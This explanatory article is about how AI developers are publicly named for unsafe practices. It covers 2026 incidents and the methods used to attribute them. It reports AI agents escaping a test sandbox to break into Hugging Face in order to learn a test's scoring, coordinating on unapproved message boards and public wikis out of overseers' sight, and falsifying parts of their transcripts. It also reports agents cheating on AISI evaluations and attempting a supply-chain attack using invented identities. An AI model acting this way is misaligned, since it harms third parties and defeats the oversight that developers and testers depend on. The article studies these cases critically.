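# How governments and evaluators publicly name AI developers for unsafe practices

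## What does it mean to name a developer for unsafe practices?

Public attribution is a published statement that names an AI developer as responsible for an unsafe model or practice, a safety incident or a breach of law. The developer is the company that trains the model, not the people who use it or build products on it. Such statements became frequent in the second half of 2026, after AI systems being tested at several companies broke into other organisations' computers.

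A government or evaluator that names a developer may be claiming that a model behaved badly in a test, that the company's system caused an incident, that the company's practices were unsafe, or that the company broke the law. Each claim needs its own evidence, but a headline can suggest all four at once.

### Models, agents and the documents developers publish

A model is a program that a developer creates through training, an automated process that uses large amounts of text, code or images to adjust the program's internal settings until it can answer questions or write software. An agent is a model that someone has given a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and that works toward the goal without a person approving each step. One model can run as hundreds of agents at once. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the agents' actions from reaching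 the outside world.

Outsiders who judge a developer rely on two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version the Preparedness Framework. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. Critics can compare either document with what the company did, but the company writes both, and outsiders can't tell from either whether anybody was watching the alerts during a given test.

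### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, announced an intrusion into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and reported more than 17,000 events in the attacker's log. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

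The announcement did not name a developer because Hugging Face did not know which model the agents were running on. It thought the model could be either a commercial one whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. In either case, someone outside the developer would have been misusing the model.

Neither was right. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had driven the intrusion during an internal test of their ability to attack computer systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company said it never intended to release. OpenAI had reduced their refusals of dangerous requests for the test so it could measure the most they could do. Hugging Face had learned the source only that week, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

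Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked on 11–13 July. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that examined the agents' records at OpenAI's request, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Their count covers 7–13 July, the period OpenAI set for the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Forlini reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, that an internal alert followed on 19 July, and that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that the agents were its own.

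### Four claims and the evidence each needs

The sentences in this table are invented, as are Company X and its model.

| Claim | Invented sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | "In our simulated office network, Company X's model deleted files without permission in 14 of 100 runs." | Records of every run, the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, and a definition of misbehaviour that the testers fixed beforehand |
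| Responsibility for an incident | "Agents that Company X was running broke into a hospital's booking system on 3 March." | Logs from the hospital that match logs at the company, or the company's own admission |
| Practice finding | "Company X tests its most dangerous models with nobody watching the alerts." | Internal policies, alert histories, staff accounts, and a standard for what a careful developer would do |
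| Breach of law | "Company X broke the law on deceptive business practices when it told customers that it monitored every test." | Proof of each element of a particular legal rule, to the standard that a court demands |

A practice finding is a conclusion that a company trains, tests, secures or monitors its models unsafely, while a test result describes how a model behaved under the conditions of the test. An episode at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows how different the two can be. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Mythos 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, accounted for most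 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for some.

Those numbers are evidence about how the models tend to act, not a verdict on two careless companies. Neither company sold its model in the configuration tested, and the AI Security Institute itself was running the evaluation. Any question about containment therefore falls at least partly on the institute, which published an update on 1 October about security changes to its own evaluations. The institute asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic later reviewed what appears to be the same episode and found Mythos 5 "very difficult to shift" from the attack once it had begun. The company said that its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

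Test results also require careful interpretation. A developer that removes safeguards to measure a model's worst behaviour will get more alarming results than one that tests only the finished product, yet it may well be the more diligent developer. A clean result does not establish good practice either. The AI Security Institute has itself said that the science is too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe.

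An incident is stronger evidence than a test because someone outside the company has suffered an actual intrusion, but it doesn't establish the cause. Between 30 July and 18 September, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of its models had broken into other organisations' systems. According to the Associated Press, all these cases arose in tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's testing. In such a case, the contractor might be at fault, or the developer might be, for handing over a dangerous model without checking where it would run.

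Evidence about what the company knew and did moves an inquiry from an incident to the company's practices. OpenAI itself supplied some of this evidence in a technical report of 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. Forlini took the report as proof that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because it had not alerted the researchers in charge of the test. OpenAI conceded that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

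Warnings look clearer in hindsight, so a fair finding about a developer's practices has to establish what staff could have recognised at the time. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry like this to take weeks or months.

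Finding that a developer's practices are unsafe also requires a standard to judge them against, and the field has few agreed ones. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because the agents keep improving, and she called for minimum standards across the industry. If she is right that securing test environments is not enough, a developer with excellent containment could still suffer an incident. Even without agreed standards, a company that ignores its own alarms or departs from its own safety framework has failed to meet a standard it set for itself.

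The last step, from unsafe practice to illegal practice, requires a rule that forbids the practice. If a legislature has never required developers to monitor their internal tests, a company can be reckless without breaking the law. Prosecutors and state lawyers therefore rely on general laws. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident, it used laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quoted Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture", which blames the company's practices for the incident. OpenAI replied, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appears to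 single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled when the suit was filed, so the legal claim remains an allegation.

A developer can also be legally at fault without being more dangerous than its competitors. A deception claim depends on the gap between what a company said and what it did. A developer that exaggerates its safeguards may therefore be more vulnerable to such a claim than one with worse safeguards that describes them honestly.

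### Who names developers, and with what powers

Among those who publicly name AI developers in the United States, state attorneys general have the most legal force. An attorney general is the chief lawyer of a state government and can investigate a company and sue it on the public's behalf. In a complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General cites authority to enforce the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices "in the public interest". Attorneys general can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give testimony. Subpoenas matter most for findings about a company's practices, because the company holds the alert histories and staff messages.

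A subpoena does not guarantee a full answer. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI responded to his office's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. Both states' lawyers plead facts "on information and belief", meaning they have grounds to assert them but have not yet proved them. Regulators, the agencies that enforce particular laws, may also have powers to inspect, issue orders or impose fines, and the extent of those powers depends on each agency's statute.

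Government testing institutes have expertise but not that power to compel. The British institute is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government. Its American counterpart, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name followed President Trump's order that federal agencies drop the term "artificial intelligence", which is described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* says the center's remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

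Both institutes thus depend on voluntary access to unreleased models. Developers have no legal duty to grant this access and can withdraw it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* traces the British arrangement to commitments that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic made before the Bletchley AI Safety Summit of 2023. The trade association techUK (2024) stressed that the British institute is not a regulator, that its tests do not certify models as "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers decide whether to release their models. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said that it would publish only a selection of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential. Such an institute can say with authority what a model did in its tests, but it has much less evidence about how the developer runs its own laboratory, and it has some reason not to offend the company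 that grants it access.

Independent evaluators such as METR, Redwood Research and the research lab Transluce have no power to compel either. They work from what a developer chooses to show them or from traces that agents leave elsewhere. On 28 September Transluce reported apparently failed attempts by AI agents to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. It said the attempts resembled activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but that it could not confidently link them to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

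Rating projects grade several developers side by side. Watchdogs, which campaign on the public's behalf, can publicise a complaint and press an official to take it up. In *California AG Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status*, for example, Public Citizen asked the Attorney General to look into the company's legal form, which is not a safety issue. It was still up to him whether to investigate.

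Victims have evidence from their own machines, which may show exactly what an intruder touched but not whose model it was. Sometimes the victim is a government. On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a public portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. His government said the agent had accessed no personal information. OpenAI replied that "our models took actions we did not intend". It thereby accepted responsibility for the incident but did not say whether its practices were at fault.

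Developers also name themselves, and do so more often than anyone else in the Associated Press timeline, which runs from July to late October 2026. In eight of its nine entries about incidents, the developer announced or confirmed that its model was involved, though Google did so only after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, and in the Medicare case Albanese made the breach public.

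## How do investigators establish whose AI system did something?

When a developer does not come forward, outsiders have to work out whose AI system was responsible. This is called technical attribution, and it relies on logs, network traffic and any text the system left behind. It can support the claim that a company's system caused an incident, but not a finding that the company was careless or broke the law.

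Investigators find traces, group those that seem to come from one actor, link the group to a developer, test other explanations and state how confident they are. A case from September 2026 involved all five steps. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts on public websites. Most were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents were working on timed web-research tasks and used the wiki to swap answers.

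### Finding traces and grouping them

The researchers had no suspect when they began searching the internet for AI agents after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model from another company, to suggest kinds of website where agents might have left messages, and its suggestions included old wikis.

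A search like this can find only what the researchers thought to look for and what the websites kept. DseWiki stores only edits longer than 64 characters, so some deleted pages can't be recovered. The researchers were also lucky that the site was so quiet. People had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade, so the roughly 13,000 edits that agents made in the week from 16 June stood out. The same messages would have been much harder to spot on a busy forum.

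After the researchers published their data, other people found more sites. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* reported that one investigator had identified 18 further sites and that Von Arx's group had credible evidence for 23. The investigators grouped the activity by identical strings of data, similar usernames, matching timestamps and repeated obscure questions, such as one about cancer prevalence in Iowa.

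Some of these links are stronger than others. Two unrelated agents might look up cancer in Iowa because two companies are using the same test. Two actors are much less likely to produce the same long string of data by chance, but anyone could have copied such a string after the researchers put their data online on 4 September. Traces from before that date are therefore better evidence, which matters because volunteers were still finding new sites a week later, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

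Investigators also have to avoid treating separate incidents as one. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that they believed the wiki agents were a separate swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The wiki agents had permission to browse the web, whereas the Hugging Face attackers had broken out of a sandbox. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face was therefore not evidence about the wiki, even though the two cases looked alike.

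### Linking the group to a developer

Network addresses are usually the first clue. Of roughly 17,000 DseWiki edits that Von Arx and colleagues attributed to agents, 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure, a service that rents out computers. OpenAI trains and runs models on Azure, and the researchers consider it the leading AI company most reliant on that service. But Azure has many other customers, and an Azure address identifies Microsoft as the computer's owner without showing which customer was renting it.

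Within minutes of an edit, requests to read the same page usually arrived from other addresses, which OpenAI lists as belonging to ChatGPT-User, its tool for fetching web pages. The wiki received 380,901 requests from those addresses in June alone. These requests are good evidence that somebody was using an OpenAI product, but that person need not have worked at OpenAI. OpenAI tells website owners in its guidance that ChatGPT-User visits pages when users ask a question. A customer's agent could leave the same trace, and so could a person who pasted a link into ChatGPT.

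A digital signature would be better proof than an address. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that one of the company's products already signs each request so that website owners can verify that it comes from ChatGPT. If developers signed all their agents' traffic, including traffic from internal tests, investigators could often skip tracing the traffic to a developer. They would still have to distinguish the developer's own agents from its customers'.

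Usernames can suggest who made an AI system, but they don't prove it, because an agent can call itself anything. About half the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". But a model may be mistaken about who made it, especially if its training text included many conversations with ChatGPT, and a hostile outsider could choose such names to frame OpenAI.

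The pattern of the names makes forgery less likely. The agents used more than 3,700 names, many containing dates, apparently because the test had given each agent a different, randomly chosen date. A forger would have had to invent this naming pattern and keep it up for weeks on a site that almost nobody visited.

The content of the tasks is more useful for grouping agents than for naming a developer. The posts describe a test with about five rounds of questions. One agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question and then, after a break, as little as 65 seconds for each later one. Many agents received identical questions, which suggests that one organisation was running the same test repeatedly. The researchers couldn't find the tasks among public tests, so they suspected a private one. But they may have missed a public version, and a contractor could have sold the same tasks to several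 developers.

The last clues came from visitors to the wiki. From 21 June, people began reading the agents' pages from 13 IP addresses in blocks that a public registry lists under OpenAI's name. Von Arx and colleagues attributed another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because the browsing patterns were very similar, which is weaker evidence than a registry entry. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

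The visits and the sudden stop could each mislead on their own. OpenAI's security staff would have good reason to read a page full of accounts named "OpenAIResearcher", whoever had written it. The test could also have ended on 22 June because it was due to end. The two events together are harder to explain as a coincidence.

### Could it have been a customer?

Von Arx and colleagues seriously considered another explanation, that an outside customer might have been running OpenAI's models on rented Azure computers. This would explain the Azure addresses, the ChatGPT-User requests and perhaps the usernames. OpenAI would then have to answer mainly for how it supervised its customers, rather than for its own testing.

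The researchers gave several reasons to doubt that an OpenAI customer was running the agents. Running thousands of agents for six weeks would be expensive and unusual for anyone outside an AI company. The tasks resembled material for training or testing a model. OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked at least one of the things the agents tried. And the agents stopped soon after OpenAI's employees arrived.

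I find the last of these the least persuasive, since OpenAI could just as easily have suspended a customer's account.

The cost argument also does little to rule out a rich customer, such as a large company whose business is testing models. The private test and the blocked behaviour are stronger evidence, although safeguards sometimes fail. The researchers claimed "strong reason to believe" that the models were OpenAI's, but only "reason to believe" that OpenAI was running them internally.

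The investigators couldn't tell whether the agents were being trained or tested. Only OpenAI had the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, so the investigators could describe what the agents posted but had to guess at much of the strategy behind it.

OpenAI at first neither confirmed nor denied the finding. It said it could not "meaningfully respond" to a report it had not seen, and that Reuters and the researchers had declined its request for access, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The company also denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and disputed one outside expert's description of the activity as attempted hacking.

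On Saturday 5 September, a day after publication, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, as LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reported. Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known and when. OpenAI had also not commented on the researchers' detailed account of how the agents behaved, according to a report from the German news agency DPA carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

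A developer's confirmation is usually the best evidence of origin, because the developer can check its own records. But it settles only the points the developer confirms. When OpenAI accepted that the agents were its own, it did not confirm the researchers' account of its employees' visits. A company might also admit to a small incident to draw attention away from a larger one, or accept blame before it has finished checking. An honest denial can also be wrong, because a developer may not recognise its own system. OpenAI did not immediately recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack.

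### Combining clues without counting them twice

Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but investigators can easily overstate it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose unknown AI agents have flooded a library's website, and five developers, including Company X, are equally likely to have made the model behind them. Before looking at any clues, an investigator gives Company X a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4.

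Each clue then multiplies the odds by the ratio of two probabilities, that of seeing the clue if Company X made the model and that of seeing it if someone else did. A clue that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds that Company X made the model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any clues | none | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The traffic comes from a cloud service that Company X uses | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
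| A security database labels the traffic "Company X" | 3 | 3 to 2 | 60% |
| Page requests come from addresses that Company X publishes for its browsing tool | 10 | 15 to 1 | 94% |

If the investigator then learns that the database applied its label only because the traffic came from that cloud service, the label adds nothing to the first clue, and its factor of 3 should be dropped. The odds become 1/4 × 2 × 10, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83%. The chance of naming the wrong company rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 6.

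The 94% figure is the probability that Company X made the model, but either Company X or a customer could have been running it. If the investigator accepts that figure and thinks there is an 80% chance that Company X was running its own model, the probability that Company X ran these agents is 0.94 × 0.8, or about 75%. This lower figure applies to a headline that blames Company X for the flood.

Investigators rarely know the factors this precisely, and different people would choose different ones. The method is still useful because investigators have to ask whether their clues are independent in order to use it. Ten news stories about one report, for example, count as one piece of evidence. Similarly, volunteers who discover a new site by matching its usernames to those on DseWiki have found more activity, but no new evidence that the DseWiki agents belonged to OpenAI.

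### When the evidence is weaker

Transluce and its collaborators faced this problem in two reports later in September. In the earlier one, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied public records from a service that scans web addresses for security threats. They found tens of thousands of requests that AI agents apparently made, including attempts to hack three providers of public data: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the statistics site Data USA and the University of New Mexico's digital library.

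The researchers linked the Australian and Data USA attempts to the DseWiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched. OpenAI had already confirmed that those agents were its own, so this also linked the attempts to OpenAI. The researchers did not make the same direct link for New Mexico.

This kind of attribution depends on how closely the activity matches. Many research agents visit Data USA and similar sites, so a shared target is weak evidence on its own. The timing is stronger evidence here, because the thousands of similar requests in the scanning records dropped sharply on the same day as the activity on DseWiki.

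Cable and colleagues also separated "higher confidence" from "moderate confidence" evidence in their timeline. They were less sure that requests from November 2025 came from the same agents as the activity from March 2026 onwards. The earlier requests sought similar data but were less sophisticated. None of the hacking attempts appeared to have succeeded, but the researchers warned that the public records were incomplete and that they could not rule out a success elsewhere.

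Cable and colleagues thought their Australian finding probably overlapped with the Medicare breach, which the prime minister made public almost as soon as their report appeared. OpenAI's admission in that case supports their attribution but doesn't fully confirm it, because the breach dated from 18 June and the failed attempts they found were on 20 and 21 June.

At the end of September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, based partly on records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. It describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including one crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used search terms that matched a DeepSearchQA question about school counsellors and racial harassment.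 DeepSearchQA is a public test that Google created.

The match with DeepSearchQA is strong evidence of what the agents were trying to do but poor evidence of who was running them, because any developer can use a public test. The tag points more directly to OpenAI, but anyone can add "OAI" to a request. The letters are also the usual abbreviation for the Open Archives Initiative, whose technical standard libraries use to share catalogue records. That probably doesn't explain tags on requests for school statistics, but it could explain them on a library's website.

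The Canadian evidence was weaker. On 28 May and 9 June, the archive recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada about divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen contained attack code. Cable and colleagues said only that the tactics were "consistent with" activity from the same period that they had attributed to OpenAI.

"Consistent with" is a weak claim, because several developers train agents on similar tasks and their agents may well arrive at similar tactics. The researchers reported the resemblance, which gave the Canadian government something to investigate, but they did not tell the public that OpenAI was responsible.

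### Investigating from inside the company

The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI already knew whose agents were responsible, but needed to establish what the agents had done and why. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, spent six days there over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received the contents of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought.

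This material let them investigate motives, which the DseWiki researchers could not do in the same way. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, not to steal an answer key. An outsider who saw only the intrusion might reasonably have assumed theft.

Even with access, the investigators reported that their data missed a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity. OpenAI supplied a broader set of transcripts for the last visit after the investigators pointed out gaps in the earlier set. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

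OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It chose 26 June to 13 July as the period to examine, and almost all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its plans to fix the problems. The investigators could therefore say a lot about the agents' behaviour but little about whether OpenAI's practices were unsafe.

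The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their experiments. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They said that, except where the text noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged considering whether a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and said this had affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their substantive findings.

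Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR have to weigh the risk of losing access when deciding how hard to push.

These are good reasons to be cautious about what the inquiry left out, but they don't show that its findings were wrong. The count of about 700 attacking agents, for instance, was unflattering to OpenAI. Outsiders also can't repeat the analysis, because OpenAI still controls most of the records behind the Hugging Face inquiry. The DseWiki researchers, by contrast, published their data, and Willison turned it into a searchable database within hours.

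### Standards from cyber attribution

Governments and security companies have argued for decades about how to attribute computer attacks, and some of their standards carry over to AI. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, rather than something that is either possible or impossible. The uncertainty exists on several levels: how the attack worked, what the attacker did in the wider operation, and who was responsible and why. The paper also treats communicating the result to the public as part of the work, because investigators have to decide how much evidence to reveal.

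Their approach suits AI incidents because an investigator may be certain that an agent carried out an attack, fairly confident about which company made the model, and unsure who was running it. A single confidence level would hide those differences. The DseWiki researchers avoided this by making a stronger claim about who made the models than about who was running them.

Intelligence agencies have tried to standardise the words used for probabilities. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015) defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. Both answers in the Company X example, 94% and 83%, count as "very likely" on this scale, so a reader given only the words could not tell that the investigator had counted a clue twice. The claim that Company X was itself running the agents, at 75%, would be only "likely".

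The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable a conclusion is, from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. An analyst might think a certain developer was probably responsible but have low confidence in that estimate because it depends on one incomplete log. AI investigators have no common scale of this kind, so one team's "moderate confidence" may mean something different from another's.

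A shared vocabulary doesn't make people trust an attribution. *Stateless Attribution* (2017), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, proposed an independent international body to attribute major cyberattacks. Experts from universities and industry would investigate and publish their findings, and governments would not be members. RAND's researchers hoped the public would find such a body more credible than a government accusing its rival.

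An equivalent body for AI would need to be independent of developers as well as governments. It would have one advantage over its cyber counterpart, because a court can order an AI company to produce its logs, while a government accused of hacking has no reason to hand over its records. Without legal powers of its own, however, the body would have to rely on public traces, as the DseWiki researchers did, or ask the developer for access on terms like those METR and Redwood accepted.

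## What do government testing institutes publish about named models?

Two government institutes publish results about named AI models, and they have access that the investigators of the DseWiki agents lacked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests models before their public release, with some of the developer's safeguards switched off. Its American counterpart, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards. Neither institute can block a release, impose a fine or order a developer to hand over a model.

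AISI's tests don't certify a model as safe. AISI is particularly cautious about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against the intentions of the people who built or use it. Its November 2025 paper *Investigating models for misalignment* described tests for this as "still nascent". In the US, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* described evaluations as a way to compare models, track trends and inform decisions.

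### Ability and behaviour

Some tests measure what a model can do when testers ask it to try, while others measure what it does without being asked. News coverage often treats the two alike, although only the second kind can show that a model misbehaved.

In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

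The models were following AISI's instructions, so the result is not evidence of misconduct by the models or by OpenAI. It is also hard to judge real-world danger from the result, because AISI had disabled the safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI thought that a larger budget or a human helper could produce better results. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

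AISI also publishes findings about model behaviour that are favourable to developers. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in the research.

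### Five models that broke the rules

AISI published less flattering results on cheating in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. The models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system, and nobody had prompted them to cheat. Another AI model then read the record of each run and flagged violations.

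All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates, each based on 475 runs. The ranges in the table show roughly how far each rate could be off by chance if the runs were independent.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11.0–17.2% |
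| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 9.6–15.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 8.5–14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 6.5–11.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 5.4–10.2% |

Chance alone would rarely produce the gap in cheating rates between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but it could easily produce the one between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. If models attempted the same tasks repeatedly, the true uncertainty is larger than the ranges suggest. AISI treats all its rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cheating. AISI also lacked full access to the written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had less material to check for cheating by those two models.

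AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training techniques substantially shape the behaviour. But it had not examined the training, so it could not tell which technique was at fault or whether a more careful developer would have avoided it. Every model from both companies cheated, so the study is better evidence of a shared problem than of one company's negligence.

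The word "cheating" also suggests an intent to deceive, which AISI did not necessarily mean to imply. Constantin reported that most of the models would not admit to doing anything wrong. AISI said that the models, when asked, called their cheating wrong less than half the time, perhaps because some had misunderstood the rules.

AISI's mistakes contributed to the most dramatic case. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to access the testing system that it set off a security alert. The model did no damage, and AISI tightened its security afterwards.

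### When the tester shares the blame

On 28 July, a week after AISI published the cheating study, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving another test. In that test, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people will install. An agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept its code into a public project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no real-world harm.

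AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

The runs were not independent, so the sevenfold difference is less damning for Anthropic than it looks. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. AISI traced most of the activity to a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. The figures show that Mythos 5 was capable of this behaviour, but they are a poor estimate of how often it would happen elsewhere.

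AISI accepted part of the responsibility. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system was monitoring the tests as they ran. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

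These errors don't fully explain the agents' misbehavior, which occurred in some runs even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. The report is therefore evidence about both the models and AISI's own practices. It contains very little about how Anthropic or OpenAI test and monitor models internally.

Accounts of AISI's tests differed in whom they presented as the attacker. The summary of *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI models as attacking people during the tests, while Willison wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". Both descriptions fit the facts, but which one a reader saw would probably affect which organisation they blamed.

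### Did GPT-6 Astra get worse?

In September AISI tested for similar behaviour in a simulation, where the agents could not reach anyone outside. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks were outside the scope of the task. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this kind of activity.

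OpenAI, by contrast, reported in its safety overview of Astra that the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in the company's own tests.

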